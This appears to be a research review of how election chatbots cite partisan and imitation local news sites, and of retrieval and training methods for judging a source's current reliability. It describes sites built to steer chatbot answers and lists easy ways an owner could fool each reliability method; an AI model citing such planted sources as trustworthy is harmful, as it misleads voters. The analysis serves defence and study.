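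Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length from a test of seven chatbots that NewsGuard analysts published in Politico in September 2026. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked about candidates and issues that those sites had recently covered. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, and 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of the sites. In 13 answers, partisan sites were the only sources cited in the text, although others appeared in a list at the end. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

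Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) illustrates the problem using two sites that covered Alaska's Senate race. The Juneau Independent, a local newsroom, reported that American Independent Media published The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. An assistant that judged sources by name could easily confuse the two, and one that distrusted every unfamiliar "Independent" in Alaska would reject the newsroom that had revealed who ran the sites.

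Some sites disclose their owners, but in places where few people look. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) reports that researchers found several local-looking sites whose privacy policies mentioned, deep in the text, that they were projects of Lincoln Media. The California Courier's website gives no information about ownership, although its Facebook page describes its mission as transparency. An assistant that opened only the article it needed would miss the disclosures in the privacy policies, and it wouldn't learn who owns the Courier even if it read the whole site.

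Many people could see answers like these. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, and Novaknown cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots. NewsGuard didn't measure whether readers believed the answers or voted differently because of them.

### NPR's test of ChatGPT and Gemini

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how NPR, the US public radio network, examined a different group of sites in October 2026. NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions, once each. ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 answers, about half.

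When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It was one of ten imitation local news sites that each promoted one Democrat. The security firm VisionHeight identified a group of 37 sites, including these ten, that promoted mostly Democrats.

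Someone had set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who. The Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement, and McCann didn't respond. The operator seems to have had chatbots in mind, because the sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages), presented many articles as questions and answers, and listed their articles in a plain-text file meant for language models.

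The sites were about five weeks old when NPR ran its test, and the models behind ChatGPT had probably finished training before the sites existed, so outdated information about the Kalamazoo Beacon is unlikely to explain the citations. Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to trust names that sound like local newspapers, which is a better explanation. ChatGPT's search tool may also have returned little else about these candidates.

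The Beacon's stories may have been accurate. NPR noted that most of the sites linked to sources such as congressional voting records. But ChatGPT was comparing candidates, and a site with 16 stories about one of them makes that candidate's plans look unusually detailed. ChatGPT's ranking could therefore be unfair to McCann's opponents even if every story on the Beacon was true.

OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements", and that the company acts when someone points out a problem. That leaves much of the checking to readers, who would need to know that the Beacon covers only one candidate. NPR then ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, and in some answers it still credited McCann with the most detailed plan.

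Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven questions. Google's first page of search results didn't include them either. Earlier in October, VisionHeight had found at least one of them there, above the established election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action", and that its AI features are built on its search rankings. Gemini's good result may therefore owe more to Google's action against these sites than to Gemini's ability to recognise them. In NewsGuard's audit a month earlier, Gemini had cited partisan sites in ten of its 24 answers.

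### How the choice of questions affects the results

NewsGuard's analysts asked only about subjects that the 12 sites had covered, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for all election questions. NewsGuard didn't measure how common questions on those subjects are. If they made up one election question in 20, and chatbots never cited the sites otherwise, the sites would appear in about 2.4% of all election answers.

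Narrow questions can still be a fair test of chatbots on local news. When few people have written about a subject (a "data void"), anyone who publishes on it can supply most of the search results. NPR asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates covered by the Wolverine State Report, one of the network's sites, and ChatGPT cited that site every time. Investors' cuts to political reporting at local newspapers have presumably created more data voids.

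States United, an American organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about election information in six states, collected in autumn 2025 and winter 2026. It did not build its questions around partisan sites. Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of links in 2026 and was the main source for questions about candidates. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. An assistant can therefore serve voters badly, even if it cites no partisan sites, by failing to send them to the officials who run the election.

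The Washington Post asked chatbots election questions and counted citations of one site, the Ballot Brief. According to Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers. The table shows the share of each chatbot's answers that cited the sites tested. A dash means there is no figure for that chatbot.

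| Chatbot | NewsGuard: 12 partisan sites | NPR: network of 37 sites | Washington Post: the Ballot Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 51% | 22% |
| Copilot | 54.2% | – | 75% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | – | – |
| Claude | 50% | – | – |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 0% | – |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | – | – |
| Grok | 29.2% | – | – |

ChatGPT did worse than Copilot in NewsGuard's audit, but Copilot cited the Ballot Brief more than three times as often as ChatGPT. A chatbot that avoids one set of sites may still rely heavily on another. Results also change over time. Claude used established voter guides from nonprofits in the Post's first round of tests, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

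Chance may also explain some of the differences, since NewsGuard had only 24 answers from each chatbot. Claude and Gemini were two answers apart. If every chatbot were equally likely to cite the sites and the answers were independent, the seven scores would still differ this much about one time in ten. The audit supports the claim that the problem is widespread much better than the claim that Grok is safer than ChatGPT.

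The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. NewsGuard's analysts suggest that this may be due more to how often the left-leaning sites published than to political bias. That is plausible, but Yang and Menczer found that most of the models they tested rated left-leaning outlets more favorably than experts did, so bias could have contributed. Counting citations per relevant article would help settle the question. If the left-leaning sites published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning ones, the chatbots cited both at about the same rate.

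Some tests combine different faults into one figure. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. We can't tell from that figure how often source selection failed. If the three faults were equally common and independent, for example, each would have affected about 54% of the answers.

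### An auditor that sells ratings

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose sources badly, and that could affect which sites and questions its analysts pick. It is less likely to distort the citation count, which anyone with copies of the answers could check. Calling a site partisan involves some judgment, but others can investigate its owners, as the Juneau Independent did in Alaska.

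The style of the questions also matters. NewsGuard's audits of false claims use leading prompts, which assume a false claim is true, and "malign actor" prompts, which ask for help spreading one. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these as a test under the conditions where the stakes are highest. That is reasonable to test, but chatbots will probably fail more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the failure rates shouldn't be read as rates for typical users.

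Even a neutral question can lead a chatbot to bad sources if it is narrow enough. In its 2024 audit, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether an Egyptian journalist had been murdered for revealing that the Ukrainian president's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million mansion. Several cited an article from ClearStory.news, a site in a Russian disinformation network. Reputable outlets had little reason to cover a made-up story, so a search for its details would tend to return the sites spreading it. The 2026 election questions, as the analysts describe them, were similarly narrow.

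NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks or months later will probably get different results, because new reporting appears and answers vary with a user's location and subscription. Claude's citations changed between the Post's two rounds, which supports this warning. A later test therefore can't easily show whether NewsGuard's original figures were right, and outsiders would need the full set of questions and answers to check them.

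NewsGuard sells source ratings, but some evidence suggests that this interest doesn't determine its results. NPR and The Washington Post, which don't sell ratings, also found chatbots relying on obscure sites built to influence them. And two NewsGuard researchers helped write the questions for a test in which chatbots did surprisingly well, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Its 30 questions were based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. Some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution.

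The chatbots may have done better on propaganda because they can check a false story against articles from other outlets, which may have debunked it. An article about McCann's plans for affordability may contain nothing to debunk, so a chatbot would have to investigate the publisher to see the problem.

### Names with a past

None of these election audits measured how a chatbot treats a once-reliable newspaper that has changed owners. The sites were new or had never earned a good reputation, so the audits mainly show that chatbots often fail to check, or at least to tell readers, who runs a site. An assistant with this weakness would probably also miss the sale of a real newspaper, but the audits can't show how much its memory of the old newspaper would worsen the error.

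An earlier NewsGuard audit is a little more relevant. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them. Lawfare describes such imitation as a growing tactic of state-backed outlets, often intended to get false claims into AI models. The impostor benefits from a reputation that someone else earned, much as the operator of a zombie site does. But here the real publication still exists and may be as good as ever, so the assistant's opinion of it is correct, and the mistake is applying that opinion to the wrong site. None of the ten companies whose chatbots NewsGuard tested replied to its request for comment.

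To measure the effect of an outdated reputation, auditors would need to compare revived sites with new ones that publish similar articles. If a chatbot cited the revived sites in 40% of answers about their subjects and the new ones in 30%, the extra ten points might come from the model's memory of the old names or from old links that push the revived sites up the search results. Auditors could separate the two by giving the chatbot one page of each kind and asking it to answer from those pages alone, so that search rankings no longer mattered.

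## Retrieval systems that check or estimate a source's present reliability

A chatbot could avoid many of the errors in these audits if it had current information about each site's reliability. Several kinds of system are designed to supply or use this information. A search engine can remove unreliable sites before the results reach the chatbot, a program can look up an outlet or assess its recent articles, and the system that writes the answer can give doubtful pages less weight. None of the published tests compared an outlet before and after a known sale, so how each system would treat a sold outlet has to be inferred.

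### Keeping borrowed reputations out of search results

In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced three new spam policies, two of which deal with sites that exploit a reputation someone else built. One of these, on expired domain abuse, covers buying a lapsed web address and filling it with content of little or no value, mainly to manipulate search rankings. Google's examples, as Practical Ecommerce's *On-page SEO* lists them, include casino sites at schools' former web addresses and medical products sold at charities' former addresses.

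Practical Ecommerce considers these examples extreme, and a revived newspaper is harder to judge. A casino has nothing to do with a school, but a site that posts local stories under a local newspaper's name looks like a newspaper. Google has to judge why the buyer wanted the domain and whether the articles are worth reading. The revived TUAW began posting four months after Google announced its policy, and MacRumors still found its articles on the first page of results. The policy may not have covered TUAW if its buyer got the domain from the previous owner before it expired.

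Google relies partly on people to notice such sites. In May 2024 it added site reputation abuse and expired domain abuse to its spam-report form, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). A former editor who recognises stolen stories can report the site, but most defunct newspapers have nobody checking their old web address.

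The policy on site reputation abuse covers websites that are still running. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) defines this abuse as third-party content that an established website hosts mainly so that the content benefits from the site's search ranking. A newspaper that lets an outside company run a section of casino reviews could fall under the policy. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving the offending pages to another established site may only transfer the problem, but moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to break the rules. Whether the same pages are acceptable can therefore depend on whether they benefit from their host's reputation.

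That principle would apply well to a newspaper that has been sold, but the policies don't seem to cover one. After a sale, the new owner is no longer a third party and the web address never lapsed, so an owner who buys a working newspaper and dismisses its reporters appears to break neither rule. The remaining policy, on scaled content abuse, could apply if the owner then publishes machine-written articles in bulk. Brown Brothers Media did this, yet its sites often ranked highly on Google News until reporters exposed the company.

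Google's penalties for site reputation abuse now also depend on where the user is. Publishers complained that the policy cost them advertising income, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover (medianet, *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission*, 2026). On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying manual demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein to try to settle the case (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). For those users, it instead uses a system that can rank the affected section of a site separately from the rest (Montti, *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*, 2026). The manual penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page can appear in search results in Berlin but not in Boston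 (Rijo, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, 2026).

Ranking a section separately from the rest of its site is probably better for an assistant, because a search engine can then push down a newspaper's casino reviews without affecting its council reports. But an assistant that uses a search engine receives only the list of results. If Google has removed a site, the assistant doesn't learn why, and if Google misses a bad site, the site's high position looks like a recommendation.

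### Looking the outlet up

An assistant can learn more about an outlet from a media background check, a short written profile of its owner, funding, political leaning and record of errors. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes having software write these profiles. Schlichtkrull made the proposal after seeing a popular chatbot deny war crimes because it had relied on Syrian state news.

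In Schlichtkrull's system, a language model first drafts a profile of the outlet from its training data. The system then runs seven preset searches on topics such as ownership and funding. A smaller model picks out passages in the results that answer a matching question, and the language model adds these answers to the profile one at a time.

Schlichtkrull scored the profiles against ones from a collection of 6,709 that volunteers had written for Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-3.5's fact recall, the share of facts in the volunteers' profile that its own profile also supported, rose from 22.7% without search to 26.1% with it. The scores are low partly because the test is noisy. The scoring software gave the volunteers' profiles only 84.1% when it compared them with themselves.

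For a newspaper that has been sold, the omissions matter more than the averages. In ten profiles that Schlichtkrull examined by hand, the model missed two historical events, a category that includes changes of owner. It also missed facts about what else an owner publishes, and the scoring method couldn't detect those omissions. Without a list of the buyer's other outlets, an assistant can't judge a sale by the buyer's record.

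Even incomplete profiles helped in a small trial with 11 researchers. When two web pages disagreed, participants found it easier to decide which to trust if they had a profile, rating the difficulty at 1.95 out of 5 instead of 2.88. When they compared GPT-4's answers with and without profiles, they preferred the answer that used a profile in 165 of 220 cases and the other answer in 26. These preferences reflect how good an answer seemed, which isn't quite the same as how often it was right.

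A profile's accuracy depends on the pages it is based on. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that those pages need checking too, as do any pages used to check them. The operator of a revived site can exploit this. For example, a system that relied on the revived Tidings would have wrongly listed Difference Media as the site's owner.

*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) replaced live searches with a saved collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets, which lets other researchers repeat the test cheaply with the same evidence. But the collection has its own cutoff date, so someone has to run the searches again to pick up an outlet's recent sale.

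The documents improved the profiles only slightly. For gpt-5-mini, fact recall rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, while the share of facts that contradicted the volunteers' profile rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The profiles also became twice as long. Seven of the eight models had higher recall with the documents, but one of them, Llama 3.3, gained less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The scoring could penalise a model for being up to date. Nichols and colleagues took the volunteers' profiles from Schlichtkrull's 2024 collection. If a newspaper was sold after that, a new profile that correctly named the buyer would contradict the old one and count as an error.

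The instructions for updating a profile can also keep outdated facts in it. They require the model to add to what it has already written without deleting anything, so that it doesn't lose facts. But the model writes the first draft from memory and may name a former owner. If a search then finds the new owner, the model is supposed to add that name and keep the old one, so the finished profile may not show which is current.

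Nichols and colleagues found explicit contradictions in three of the 108 profiles they read. In two of the three, the contradiction arose during updating. In one, Llama 3.3 wrote that it had found no notable failed fact-checks for a Boston television station, and later added that someone had cited the station for distorting facts. The researchers suggest telling the model to revise or remove statements that new evidence contradicts. When a source changes owners, however, it would be better to keep both owners' names with dates, because an assistant needs to know who the former owner was to judge articles from before the sale.

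Local newspapers had the weakest profiles. The researchers scored each profile from 0 to 3 for how much it revealed about an outlet's credibility, and 71% of the 34 local outlets in their sample scored 1 or less. One profile of The Jackson Sun noted no public record of the paper failing a fact-check. Few fact-checkers examine local papers, so the same would be true of most of them, whether or not they were reliable.

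### Where in the process a profile helps

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues tested how a system should use information about a publisher. They searched Google for evidence on 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged. For 611 of the claims, GPT-4 found at least one page in favour and one against. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of those.

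The researchers then tried removing pages from unreliable publishers, adjusting the ranking of passages based on the publishers' backgrounds, and showing the model each publisher's background beside the passage when it answered. The table gives the results on the 611 claims with background information from Media Bias/Fact Check. The scores are out of 100 and give equal weight to performance on true and false claims. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 486 of the claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would be right 80% of the time.

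| Use of the publisher's background | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Removing pages | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Adjusting the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Shown beside the passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

The gains are small, but the pattern is plausible. Ge and colleagues suggest that reducing a written background to a single score loses information, and that a credible page may not contain the evidence a question needs. For a newspaper that has been sold, the lost information would include the date of the sale. A system that filters pages by publisher would either keep the new owner's articles along with the old staff's or remove both. A model that can read that the newspaper dismissed its reporters in 2025 could treat its 2018 articles differently from those published after the dismissals.

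Ge and colleagues also used a language model to write backgrounds for publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover. Including these backgrounds beside the passages in the model's input raised scores by about a point or less. Using them to remove pages lowered scores by about 4 points for Llama and 2 for Mistral. This is a good reason to give automatic profiles to the model as context rather than use them to discard pages.

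People aren't necessarily better judges of publishers. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 96% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Some annotators may have relied on old reputations too, though Ge and colleagues didn't ask them why they trusted a source.

### Judging recent articles without the name

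A background check works only if someone has written about the outlet. If nobody has, a system can still read what the outlet publishes. Eldifrawi and colleagues built their rating system for new sites with no reputation, but the same approach could work for a site whose reputation is out of date.

The system receives a set of dated articles without the publisher's name. For each one, Llama 3.3 judges whether the facts match Google search results, whether the title is honest, and whether the text is politically biased or uses propaganda techniques. The system adds up these judgments, giving recent articles more weight. A decision tree, which is a short series of tests on the totals, then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

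Withholding a publisher's name protects the system from the model's assumptions about that publisher, some of which may be invented. When Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to rate gooddaytemple.com from its name, it produced a description of a Californian food charity with a published address and a four-star rating from Charity Navigator. They report that the description was false, and Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site's credibility as low.

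In a test on 60 sites, half of them new and half well known, a system that read the sites' articles matched Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating 92% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5 answering from its own knowledge. All the articles dated from after Llama 3.3's release. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because it had learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites, but the result is still encouraging for assessing outlets unknown to a model.

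Giving recent articles more weight was what raised the accuracy of the predicted factuality ratings from 90% to 95%. The formula is

weight = 1 / (years before the outlet's latest article + 1)

where the system counts only calendar years. An article from the same year as the latest one has a weight of 1, an article from the year before has a weight of 1/2, and so on.

Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles a year from 2023 to 2026. A new owner took over on 1 January 2026, and accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. The weights for the four years, starting with the latest, are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 2.083. The three years before the sale contribute 1.083 of that, so

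estimated accuracy = (1 × 60% + 1.083 × 95%) / 2.083 = 78%

Counting all the articles equally would give 86%, so the weighting helps. But the newspaper is now right only 60% of the time, and the estimate is still 18 points too high after a year under the new owner. A second year like the first would lower it only to 72%.

The formula accounts for the passage of time but not for the newspaper's sale, and its estimate also depends on how much the newspaper publishes. The table shows the estimate at the end of 2026 in four versions of the example, all of which set the newspaper's true accuracy under the new owner at 60%.

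| What happened in 2026 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sale on 1 January, 100 articles | 78% |
| Sale on 1 July, 100 articles | 87% |
| Sale on 1 January, 20 articles | 90% |
| Sale on 1 January, 1,000 articles | 63% |

If a newspaper is sold in July, the formula still gives full weight to half a year of the old staff's work. A newspaper that publishes much less after losing its reporters also keeps most of its old score, because its archive outweighs the few new articles. The score falls much faster when an owner floods the site with machine-written text. Unfortunately, other people are least likely to notice the decline of a local paper that has lost its reporters.

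If the date of the sale is known, the simplest remedy is to rate articles from before and after it separately. A change-point model could do something similar when the date is uncertain. Eldifrawi and colleagues found no errors in their main test on sites with eight or more articles, so a local newspaper might publish enough to rate within a few weeks of a sale.

With fewer articles, one mistake can change a site's rating. The researchers had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The recent article had 71% of the weight, so when the model wrongly classified it as fully factual, the site's rating rose from medium to high. Their only article from Fox News was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the whole site as highly credible.

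The reported improvements don't show that the system can detect a decline in a site's reliability. For CBS Sports, the two articles the model rated mixed or misleading were from 2016, and giving them less weight raised the site's rating to match the one from Media Bias/Fact Check. Eldifrawi and colleagues say CNET followed the same pattern. Testing whether the system detects decline would require sites that had recently become less reliable and ratings recent enough to reflect the change.

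Some facts about a publisher also can't be learned from its articles. The revived Tidings and TUAW reworked other sites' stories, and a reworked story can be accurate, neutral and honestly titled, so a system that rates only the text could rate such a site highly. It would also fail to detect that a newspaper had stopped covering the council, because it scores only published articles.

### Comparing sources with each other

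*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), which estimates reliability by checking whether sources agree. The system adapts the idea behind truth discovery to language models.

The system asks a set of factual questions and answers each one separately from every source's documents. If an answer doesn't match the documents it supposedly came from, the system replaces it with "I don't know". It starts by trusting all the sources equally and takes the most common answer to each question as correct. A source's reliability is then

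reliability = answers that match the chosen ones / questions the source answered

As in other truth discovery methods, the system then reweights the sources and repeats the process until the estimates settle. When a user later asks a question, it checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them. In one example, it correctly favored a source with an estimated reliability of 0.89 over two with estimates of about 0.3.

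The researchers tested the system on artificial sources, which they filled with true and false documents. The table shows how often Llama 3 answered correctly when some of nine sources were right 10% of the time and the rest 90%.

| Method | 1 bad source | 5 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Majority vote | 74.0% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
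| Vote with true reliabilities | 74.5% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a system given each source's true reliability, even when most sources were unreliable. But each unreliable source gave a false answer chosen at random from nine possibilities, so two of them rarely gave the same one. Sites under one owner would all repeat the same claim, and RA-RAG might treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. Unlike Dong and colleagues' method, it doesn't try to detect copying.

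A recently sold newspaper would keep its old weight until someone estimated its reliability again. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a reliable source that suddenly spreads falsehoods after someone hacks its account. They recommend periodic updates and suggest that future systems revise their estimates continuously.

An update would help only if its questions concerned recent articles. Suppose the system finds answers to 120 questions in the newspaper's archive, but only 12 come from articles published after the sale. If the old articles are right 95% of the time and the new ones 60%, the newspaper scores 91.5%. Restricting the questions to the new articles would give a fairer estimate, though it would rest on only 12 answers.

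The score also doesn't measure coverage. Answering "I don't know" doesn't lower a source's score, so a newspaper isn't penalised when it stops reporting on the school board. If only the new owner's site has an answer about the school levy, that answer wins the vote however low the site's score is. Hwang and colleagues recognise that specialised topics are hard to cross-check because few sources cover them. Much local news is hard to cross-check for the same reason.

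In their real-world test, they used Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts by an X account that shares breaking news. They didn't test any newspapers. The system estimated the account's reliability at 0.66, compared with 0.74 when people checked the posts by hand. It was more accurate in judging the politicians' individual statements, which other sources had discussed at length. A newspaper's exclusive stories would probably be even harder to check than the posts, because at first nobody else has reported them.

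### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

A system that has a credibility score for each document still needs a way to make the model use those scores. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the calculations in the model's attention heads, which pick out relevant parts of the text, while the model is answering.

Their method first finds the attention heads that most influence whether the model gives a false answer. The researchers give the model several good documents and one false document, and measure how likely the model is to produce the false answer. They then make one head ignore the false document and measure again. If the false answer becomes much less likely, that head is influential. After repeating this on 100 questions, they select the most influential heads. When the model answers new questions, these heads give less attention to documents with lower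 credibility scores.

In one test, Llama 3 answered 64.3% of trivia questions correctly when given four good documents. Adding one false document reduced this to 36.8%. Writing each document's credibility score in the prompt raised accuracy to 53.5%, and using the scores to adjust the model's attention heads raised it to 64.4%. Both improvements assume perfect scores. When GPT-3.5 scored the documents instead, adjusting the attention heads reached 62.2%, while leaving out documents with low scores reached 57.7%.

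Merely stating the scores helped Llama 3 but lowered the older Llama 2's accuracy on the same questions from 28.0% to 23.1%. Ge and colleagues had more success with written backgrounds, perhaps because a description gives the model reasons that a number alone doesn't.

The method relies on credibility scores supplied to it, so its treatment of a sold newspaper depends entirely on the newspaper's score. If that score comes from the newspaper's old reputation, the method will make the mistake worse by turning the model's attention away from better sources. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 judged each document separately, which might catch a badly written article but wouldn't reveal who had bought the newspaper.

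Even a correct score can have too strong an effect, because the method stretches the scores to fill the whole range from 0 to 1:

adjusted score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose an assistant has three pages about the levy, one of them from the sold newspaper, whose score it has lowered from 95% to 84% as a precaution. If the other two pages score 95% and 90%, their adjusted scores are 1 and 0.55, and the newspaper's is 0. The selected heads would then give the newspaper no weight, although the assistant still expects 84% of its articles to be right. If every page were poor, the best would still get a score of 1. A fixed scale would distinguish mild caution from outright distrust.

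### Cost, coverage and manipulation

The systems differ in what they cost, which outlets they can handle and how easily a site's owner could fool them.

| Approach | Main cost to the assistant | Small and non-English outlets | An easy way to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search policies | None | Google decides; rules differ in Europe | Buy a site before it closes |
| Background checks | Several searches per outlet | Little to find on local outlets | Publish a false ownership history |
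| Judging recent articles | Four judgments per article | Can rate unknown outlets, but tested only in English | Rework accurate stories |
| RA-RAG | Regular re-estimation | Needs several sources on the same facts | Run many sites that agree |
| CrAM | Access to the model's internals | Depends on who supplies the scores | Obtain a high score |

Time and expense matter most for systems that have to check many outlets. Judging eight articles from one site takes 32 model judgments and at least eight searches. Checking all of the 13,000 or so sites that NewsGuard rates would take more than 400,000 judgments each time. On a single graphics processor, RA-RAG took about 20 minutes to estimate the reliability of 20 sources and nearly 15 hours for 1,000. With 1,000 sources, consulting just the four most reliable relevant ones then reduced the cost of answering a question from 9.6 cents to less than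 a tenth of a cent, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

An assistant could save its background check of a newspaper, reuse it for every question that involves that newspaper, and repeat it when it learns of a sale or mass resignations. This works less well for small outlets, because their changes of ownership get little press coverage. For these outlets, the assistant could look for changes it can detect itself, such as a gap in publication or a sudden rise in the number of articles, and judge recent articles only when it finds such a change.

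Using CrAM requires modifying a model's internal calculations. Researchers can do this with open-weight models such as Llama, and OpenAI or Google could do it with their own models. A company that builds a news assistant on someone else's chatbot usually can't, but it can put a written profile in the prompt.

Outlets in languages other than English are at a disadvantage throughout. Media Bias/Fact Check is American, and Nichols and colleagues warn that web searches cover some regions and languages much better than others. A Kenyan newspaper might therefore get a thin profile even if its reporting is good. Judging the newspaper by its articles would be fairer in principle, but the system checks facts with Google searches and might treat a lack of search results as a lack of evidence.

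Another weakness is that the system that judges recent articles accepts the publication dates it receives. A new owner could put this year's date on the old staff's best work, and those articles would then count at full weight. Copies that a public web archive saved before the sale would reveal the false dates, and would also reveal rewritten articles like those at TUAW.

Combining the methods would make manipulation harder, because a trick that works on one often fails on another. Reworked stories may pass a fact-check, but searching for their wording can lead to the original publisher. A network of sites can produce false agreement, but a background check may show that someone registered nearly all of them at once, as with the network in NPR's test. An owner could still get past all these checks by paying for accurate, original reporting, and readers would have little reason to object until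 the owner stopped paying for it.

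## Training models to notice change, and testing whether they do

Systems that check sources avoid relying on the model's own opinion of a newspaper. Developers could also change how a model forms that opinion, so that it learns which period a reputation covers. Researchers have tried several parts of this approach, but none seem to have combined them and tested the result on outlets that changed owners.

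### How training ties trust to a name

A model can learn which sources to believe without being told, and this affects what it later learns from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They gave famous people made-up aliases, then trained the model on questions and answers about the people under those aliases (such as what "xyz" did for a living) and on one-line definitions of who each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as the name of its source. Definitions under the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, and those under the second never did.

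In a second stage, the model read new definitions under both strings, with no questions to check them against. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had appeared under the reliable string. It had therefore learned more from the source with the good record, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The effect was small but statistically clear, and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

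A newspaper's name could work like the reliable string. A model trained on years of accurate reporting under the name may absorb more of whatever appears under it next, including the new owner's articles if they reach the training data. The researchers also tried a version in which definitions under the reliable string were true 95% of the time and those under the unreliable string were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions under the reliable string more than true ones under the unreliable string, even though other training text contradicted the false ones.

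Later information about the source might not undo this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined the model's internal activity as it answered a question, to work out which string had come with the definition. They couldn't in their standard set-up, which suggests that the model had kept the claim but not its origin. If the same is true of news articles, telling an assistant that a newspaper has declined could make it doubt the next article but not the claims it absorbed from earlier ones during training.

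In one test in this experiment with aliases, the model absorbed more from a third string it had never seen than from the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. The strings' reliability never changed, so an obvious extension would be a third stage in which the reliable string starts to introduce false definitions, to measure how many the model reads before it stops absorbing them.

A model may keep some record of when it learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity encodes how recently it learned something in training. But developers usually shuffle training text, so the text a model learned from most recently isn't necessarily the most recently written.

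### Putting the web address in front of the text

In ordinary training, a model often reads web pages without seeing their addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address in front of each page for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way read a third less text than an ordinary model and matched its average score on ten standard tests.

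The address also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. When they put the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, in front of common-sense questions, the model got 53.6% right. With the address of a trivia site, the same model got 60.9% right.

Gao and colleagues then replaced every address with a random string, and the model did just as well on average. So the training benefit seems to come from grouping pages by source, whatever the source is called. Addresses with few pages also contributed to the benefit, which is encouraging for small newspapers.

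But everything ever published at an address falls into one group. Suppose a newspaper publishes the same number of articles every year and is right 95% of the time for ten years, then 60% of the time for two years after a sale. The group is right 89% of the time. A model that learned this figure would trust the old articles slightly too little and the new ones far too much.

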